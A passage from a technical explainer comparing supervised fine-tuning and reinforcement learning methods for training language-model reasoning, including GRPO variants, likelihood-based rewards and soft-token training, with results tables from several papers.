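The first SFT stage greatly improved instruction following but left the model well below R1-Zero in mathematics. The reinforcement learning that followed raised it almost to R1-Zero's level. With a base model this strong, SFT mainly controlled the form of the reasoning.

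Weaker models may gain more from imitation than from reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also ran large-scale reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model, which then reached 47.0% on AIME 2024. The same base model reached 72.6% after training only to imitate R1's outputs.

### Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning

In *R1-Code-Interpreter*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained language models to decide when to reason in words and when to write and run Python code. A model could run up to five programs per question. The researchers collected 144 kinds of puzzle and planning task, using 107 for training and 37 for testing. For SFT, they had GPT-4o write solutions and kept 6,500 that reached the right answer. They then trained the models with GRPO, using five samples per question.

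The table gives the average accuracy on the 37 test tasks.

| Qwen 2.5 model | Before training | After SFT | After SFT and GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 20.1 | 48.0 | 51.5 |
| 7 billion | 38.1 | 57.0 | 60.6 |
| 14 billion | 44.4 | 60.1 | 64.1 |

SFT produced most of the improvement at every model size. Chen and colleagues also ran GRPO without SFT on the two smaller models, and it did worse than GRPO after SFT.

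On the training tasks, SFT raised the smallest model's accuracy from 17.1% to 50.9%. If all questions were equally hard, this would have cut the share of groups of five with no gradient from 39% to 6%. The real shares were probably higher, because accuracy varied widely between tasks. This variation also made reinforcement learning less stable. Reward rose much more smoothly in training on a single arithmetic puzzle than in training on all 107 tasks.

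GPT-4o was stronger than any of the students, so they also learned methods from its solutions that they might not have found themselves. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the benefit came from a higher $p_0$.

Similar evidence comes from a task that depends more on judgement than calculation. Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection*, trained an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model to reason about internet memes. They used one dataset of English memes labelled as hateful or not, and another of Arabic images labelled as propaganda, not propaganda, not a meme, or other. The SFT examples included reasoning written by GPT-4.1, which was given the correct labels.

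In the table, macro-F1 is an average over the classes that gives each class equal weight, however rare it is.

| Training | Hateful memes, accuracy | Hateful memes, macro-F1 | Arabic memes, accuracy | Arabic memes, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2 | 0.69 | 63.1 | 0.28 |
| GRPO alone | 76.8 | 0.75 | 70.9 | 0.33 |
| SFT alone | 79.2 | 0.78 | 70.3 | 0.54 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 81.2 | 0.79 | 72.9 | 0.58 |
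| SFT, then GRPO with a length reward | 82.0 | 0.80 | 72.6 | 0.60 |

On the Arabic memes, GRPO alone came within two points of the accuracy it reached after SFT, but its macro-F1 was far lower. The problem is hard to see in accuracy because a model that always answered "not propaganda" would be right 66% of the time. The two rarest classes each make up 5% of the training data. If the untrained policy also seldom outputs them, most groups sampled for those images contain no correct label, so the correctness reward gives no gradient. This would explain the low macro-F1, although Kmainasi and colleagues did not test it directly.

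GRPO also tended to shorten the reasoning while the reward kept rising, especially on the Arabic data. The model could answer without using $z$ much, so shortening $z$ did little to lower the reward. SFT on written reasoning reduced this tendency, and the length reward, which penalised very short reasoning, stabilised training further. These results come from a single random seed.

### Why a high SFT score can mislead

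Kmainasi and colleagues compared three kinds of SFT data on the Arabic memes. Macro-F1 ranged from 0.43 to 0.54 after SFT and from 0.56 to 0.58 after GRPO, so the large differences between the three versions had almost disappeared.

The model with the higher score can even provide less learning signal for GRPO. Suppose model A always solves 50 of 100 problems and never solves the rest, while model B solves every problem 40% of the time. Model A has the higher score, but each of its groups contains only successes or only failures, which provides no learning signal. Nearly every group of 16 samples from model B contains both successes and failures.

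*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* found two measures that predict performance after RL better than accuracy after SFT does. One is pass@$k$ for large $k$, where pass@$k$ is the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts. In the example, pass@16 is 50% for model A and almost 100% for model B. The other measure is the loss on reasoning examples held out from training.

Training on one kind of reasoning can also prepare a model poorly for another. Chen and colleagues tried starting from models that had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's long written reasoning. Before SFT on the code examples, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 28.7% when asked to solve the tasks by writing code, compared with 41.5% for the ordinary Qwen model. After SFT, the scores were 53.1% and 57.0%. Chen and colleagues suggest that heavy training on reasoning in words had weakened the model's ability to code.

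### Prompts that the model never solves

Even a good starting model will fail on every sample for some prompts. Those prompts give standard GRPO no training signal about correctness, although they are often the ones that would improve the model most.

Cai and colleagues combine a curriculum with a small amount of teaching. Each round has three steps:

1. The model attempts every training problem up to 256 times, and the number of attempts before the first success determines the problem's difficulty. The process repeats with three random seeds.
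2. The researchers choose 10 problems that the model barely solves and 10 that lie just beyond its reach. A teacher model writes solutions to these 20 problems, and the student trains on them with SFT.
3. GRPO then trains on a range of difficulties. The range includes hard problems but keeps enough that the model can sometimes solve.

Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, three rounds of the curriculum raised pass@256 on three mathematics benchmarks by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the original models. Ordinary GRPO lowered it by an average of 0.5 points, though its effect ranged from a loss of 18 points to a gain of 25. With Qwen3-8B, however, ordinary GRPO scored higher than the curriculum on two of the three benchmarks.

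The teacher's solutions may account for part of the gain. Answer formatting may also contribute, because some original models scored surprisingly low. Qwen3-8B, for example, solved only 20.3% of MATH500 problems on the first attempt.

Yan and colleagues developed S-GRPO for vision-language models. If all five sampled answers fail, it replaces the least likely one with the reference answer and gives that a reward of 1. The mean reward is then 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the reference answer gets an advantage of 2 and each failure gets −0.5. If any sampled answer succeeds, training proceeds as usual.

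This changes the expected gradient as well as the noise, because the correct answer's contribution no longer shrinks with its probability. In effect, the method performs an imitation step only until the model begins to succeed.

Yan and colleagues compared it with SFT on image captions and chest X-ray reports. CIDEr and BLEU-1 in the table measure overlap with reference texts. The last two columns show how well the model still followed general instructions after training on each task.

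| Method | Captions (CIDEr) | X-rays (BLEU-1) | Instructions after captions | Instructions after X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.23 | 0.12 | 70.4 | 70.4 |
| GRPO | 0.27 | 0.12 | 74.1 | 70.6 |
| SFT | 1.02 | 0.34 | 34.1 | 63.7 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.34 | 41.2 | 65.0 |
| S-GRPO | 1.01 | 0.34 | 73.9 | 71.0 |

GRPO hardly improved the model on either task. With SFT, the model learned both tasks, but its general abilities were damaged, and later reinforcement learning repaired little of the damage. With S-GRPO, it learned the tasks about as well as with SFT and kept its general abilities. Inserting the reference answer into every group, even groups that already had a success, gave almost the same caption score but lowered the instruction-following score to 71.8.

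All these tasks require answers without a chain of thought. In mathematics, a dataset may contain only the final number, so there is no reasoning to insert. Inserting only the number would teach the model to skip the reasoning, so the method would need complete written solutions, as SFT does.

### New strategies from familiar steps

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model anything that pretraining did not. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that it often raises accuracy on the first attempt without improving pass@$k$ for large $k$. This fits the view that reinforcement learning mainly makes the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find by repeated sampling. The average result for ordinary GRPO in Cai and colleagues' experiments also fits this view.

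With a commercial language model, nobody can check whether a strategy was already in the pretraining data. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) therefore built a small artificial language and trained a model on it from scratch. Each rule expands one symbol into a short string or contracts that string back into the symbol, so `b` can become `dff` and `dff` can become `b`. They pretrained the model on random chains of single expansions and contractions.

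In the reinforcement learning task, the model had to reduce a long string to one symbol within 256 tokens. It earned a reward of 1 for correctly formatted steps that ended in the right symbol, even if some steps broke the rules. At difficulty 1, the model could solve the problem within the limit using single contractions. Each further level required one more step than would fit, so the model needed shortcuts.

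The table gives the percentage of problems that the pretrained model solved at least once, out of 16 at each level.

| Attempts | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 50.0 | 6.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,024 | 62.5 | 18.8 | 6.3 | 0 | 0 |

After GRPO, the model solved problems from the two hardest levels within 16 attempts, although it had trained only on levels 1 to 3. It first became better at single contractions, then began to combine several into one step. For example, if `ae` contracts to `c` and `bc` contracts to `a`, it could rewrite `bae` directly as `a`. Later, it began to apply independent contractions at the same time.

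Abdulsalam and colleagues also tried rejection fine-tuning, which samples solutions, keeps those that succeed and trains the model to copy them. The model improved faster at first but then stopped improving. It also produced many new kinds of step, but most were invalid, so the shortcuts did not come from more exploration alone.

GRPO can do better because it also learns from failures. Suppose $n$ of $G$ samples succeed, and a certain kind of step appears in $k^+$ successes and $k^-$ failures. Adding up the GRPO advantages of the samples that contain the step gives

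$$\sqrt{n(G-n)}\left(\frac{k^+}{n}-\frac{k^-}{G-n}\right).$$

Suppose 4 of 16 samples succeed, and an invalid step appears in one success and nine failures. The step occurs in 25% of the successes and 75% of the failures, so GRPO tends to make it less likely. Rejection fine-tuning uses only the successes, so it trains the model to copy the step.

The pretraining data also mattered. When it contained few contractions, the shortcuts never became common. Abdulsalam and colleagues then raised the number of contractions but scattered them among other steps, which did not help either. Reinforcement learning could compress contractions only if the pretraining data had included several in a row.

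Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, behaved similarly when trained to simplify logic circuits. After SFT taught it to remove one gate at a time, it rarely solved circuits that needed shortcuts, even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, with 16 attempts per circuit, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each of four increasing levels of difficulty. On 7 of 9 test circuits, it also correctly applied one shortcut that training had never required.

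These results show that reinforcement learning can produce strategies that the starting model almost never uses, but not that the starting probability was zero. With no successes in 16,384 attempts at a level, the average success rate could still be as high as 0.02%. Easy problems also gave GRPO early rewards, and what the model learned from them carried over to harder ones. The token limit was part of what made the hard problems hard, and with more tokens the original model might have solved some of them by its usual method.

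### Scoring reasoning by the likelihood of the answer

A 0/1 check requires a program that can recognise a correct answer, which is difficult for a mathematical proof. Another option is to reward a line of reasoning by how likely it makes the reference answer $a^*$. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, do this in a method called JEPO. The simplest version maximises the average of $\log\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,z)$, a lower bound on the log-probability of the answer. Its gradient for one sample is

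$$\log\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,z)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)+\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,z).$$

The first term is REINFORCE with the log-likelihood as the reward. The second trains the model to predict the answer from the reasoning it has just written.

The logarithm matters most when success is rare. Suppose one line of reasoning gives the answer a probability of $10^{-8}$ and another gives it $10^{-10}$. The model would almost certainly fail a 0/1 check after either, and the two probabilities differ by only about $10^{-8}$. Their logarithms differ by 4.6, which is enough to favour the better reasoning. Lin and Ie studied the same kind of amplification.

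But the average logarithm penalises bad samples heavily. Suppose a policy writes good reasoning half the time, which gives the answer a probability of 0.5, and bad reasoning the other half, which gives it 0.0001. The true log-probability of the answer is −1.39, but the average logarithm is −4.95. JEPO's improved version averages the probabilities of several samples before taking the logarithm. With four samples, the bound in this example rises to −1.90.

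On MATH, a dataset with short answers, the four-sample version trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to about the same test accuracy as reinforcement learning with an automatic check. With 70 billion parameters, it reached 70% accuracy, slightly better than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning did better on the training problems, which suggests that it overfitted more.

Tang and colleagues then used Numina, a dataset in which the automatic checker could not handle at least 40% of the answers. JEPO could learn from the whole dataset. When a language model helped grade the results, JEPO ended slightly ahead of reinforcement learning with the checker. They also tried a combination that uses the checker's reward if at least one sample earns it and JEPO if every sample fails. This combination did well on both measures and, unlike S-GRPO, needs no written solution to insert.

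The second term in the gradient can cause co-adaptation. If its weight is too high, the model learns to predict the training answers whatever the reasoning contains. A weight of 0.01 or less worked well for short answers. For proofs, a weight of about 1 worked much better, possibly because the reasoning there is only an outline and the model still has to learn to write the full proof.

Training with JEPO gave unseen proofs a higher likelihood than SFT did. This is weaker evidence than the results on MATH, because a valid proof can differ completely from the reference proof. Tang and colleagues did not check whether the proofs the model wrote were correct.

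### When a likelihood is less noisy than a check

Tang and colleagues prove that if an answer has only one acceptable form, using its probability as the reward is never noisier than sampling an answer and checking it.

The comparison changes when an answer can take several forms, such as 1/2 and 0.5. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, analyse this case. Let $A$ be the total probability of all $N$ correct forms for a given line of reasoning. One can estimate $A$ by picking one correct form at random and multiplying its probability by $N$, or by sampling an answer from the model and checking it. In the worst case, when the model gives all its correct probability to a single form, the variances are

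$$\text{likelihood: }(N-1)A^2,\qquad \text{check: }A(1-A).$$

The check therefore has the lower worst-case variance when $A$ is greater than $1/N$.

| Chance of a correct answer | Correct forms | Variance of likelihood (worst case) | Variance of check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 0.0099 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.0009 | 0.0099 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.0999 | 0.0099 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

Likelihoods are thus most useful early in training, when $A$ is small, and for answers with few acceptable forms. Zhou and colleagues chose the check for their experiments because the answers to many questions can take a large number of acceptable forms.

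A dataset usually lists only one form of each answer, and JEPO scores only that one. This removes the noise from picking a form, but a model gets no credit for reasoning that leads to "0.5" if the reference is "1/2". On Numina, ordinary reinforcement learning improved accuracy without making the reference answers any more likely, so it probably made other correct forms more likely.

Zhou and colleagues also find successful reasoning another way, by training a second model that receives the answer as a hint and writes reasoning that leads to it. The main model then learns from this reasoning, with weights that depend on how often the reasoning leads to a correct answer and how likely the main model is to write it without the hint. The second factor gives less weight to reasoning that makes sense only to someone who already knows the answer.

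Over a long text, that second factor becomes extreme. If each of 1,000 tokens is 1% less likely without the hint, the ratio for the whole text is 0.00004. Zhou and colleagues instead use the average ratio per token, 0.99 in this example. This adds some bias but greatly reduces the noise. They report consistent improvements over strong baselines with Qwen models on mathematics, coding and science questions.

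### Reasoning with soft tokens

Reasoning tokens can also be relaxed. Normally, the model samples one token, and that token's vector becomes the next input. With soft tokens, the next input is the average of all the token vectors, weighted by their probabilities. If the model gives "add" a probability of 0.7 and "multiply" 0.3, the next input is 0.7 times the vector for "add" plus 0.3 times the vector for "multiply".

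This removes the random choice, so the same question always produces the same soft reasoning. If the model samples 32 answers, they all follow identical reasoning, so their rewards can be used to compare the answers but not the reasoning. Backpropagation could in principle train the reasoning through all its steps, but this takes so much memory that one earlier method, Coconut, used only six steps.

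*Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* solves this by adding random noise to each blend. If $h_t$ is the blend at step $t$ and $\tilde h_t$ is the noisy version that the model reads, then

$$\tilde h_t=h_t+\sigma\varepsilon_t,\qquad \log\pi_\theta(\tilde h_t)=-\frac{\|\tilde h_t-h_t\|^2}{2\sigma^2}+\text{constant},$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is Gaussian noise and $\sigma$ sets its size, here about a third of the typical size of a token's vector. Different samples now follow different reasoning, and REINFORCE can compare them. If a noisy input led to a better answer than average, the update moves the blend towards it. The method scales to hundreds of reasoning tokens because it doesn't need to backpropagate the final reward through the whole chain. It also gives up the detailed derivatives that make Gumbel-softmax less noisy than REINFORCE.

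The paper compares ordinary discrete training with soft training and with a "fuzzy" version, which adds the same noise to what is almost a single token. The table shows the percentage of MATH-500 problems each model solved when run with ordinary discrete tokens after training. The single attempt always used the most probable token, while the 32 attempts used random sampling.

| Model and training data | Attempts | Before training | Discrete | Fuzzy | Soft |
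|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, MATH | 1 | 38.0 | 49.1 | 48.5 | 44.5 |
| | 32 | 82.0 | 78.7 | 81.5 | 82.2 |
| Qwen 3B, MATH | 1 | 29.0 | 59.0 | 58.1 | 54.7 |
| | 32 | 81.0 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 1 | 44.4 | 20.2 | 44.6 | 44.7 |
| | 32 | 79.8 | 45.4 | 83.1 | 83.9 |

With one attempt per problem, soft and fuzzy training usually did about as well as discrete training or slightly worse. With 32 attempts, they did better than discrete training on the Llama models. Much of this advantage came from keeping abilities that discrete training lost. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model solved almost the same share of problems in 32 attempts before and after soft training on MATH. Discrete training made the models more certain of each next token, which reduced the variety of their solutions. The results for Qwen were mixed. On harder olympiad problems, discrete training was slightly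 ahead even with 32 attempts.

The last two rows are unusual. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model already did well on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Discrete training on GSM8K severely damaged its performance on the harder MATH-500 problems, while soft training did not.

The soft-trained models generally ran best with discrete tokens, so they avoided the usual mismatch between soft training and discrete use. This may be partly because they had read only discrete tokens in pretraining. The noise may also have prevented them from storing precise information in the weights of a blend of tokens.

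*SofT-GRPO* (2025) adds Gumbel noise to the token scores and then applies Gumbel-softmax. The model's input is still a weighted average of real token vectors, whereas Gaussian noise can produce an input unlike any such average. On models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, SofT-GRPO beat discrete GRPO by an average of 0.13 percentage points with one attempt and 2.19 points with 32. Here too, nearly all of the gain came from a greater variety of solutions.
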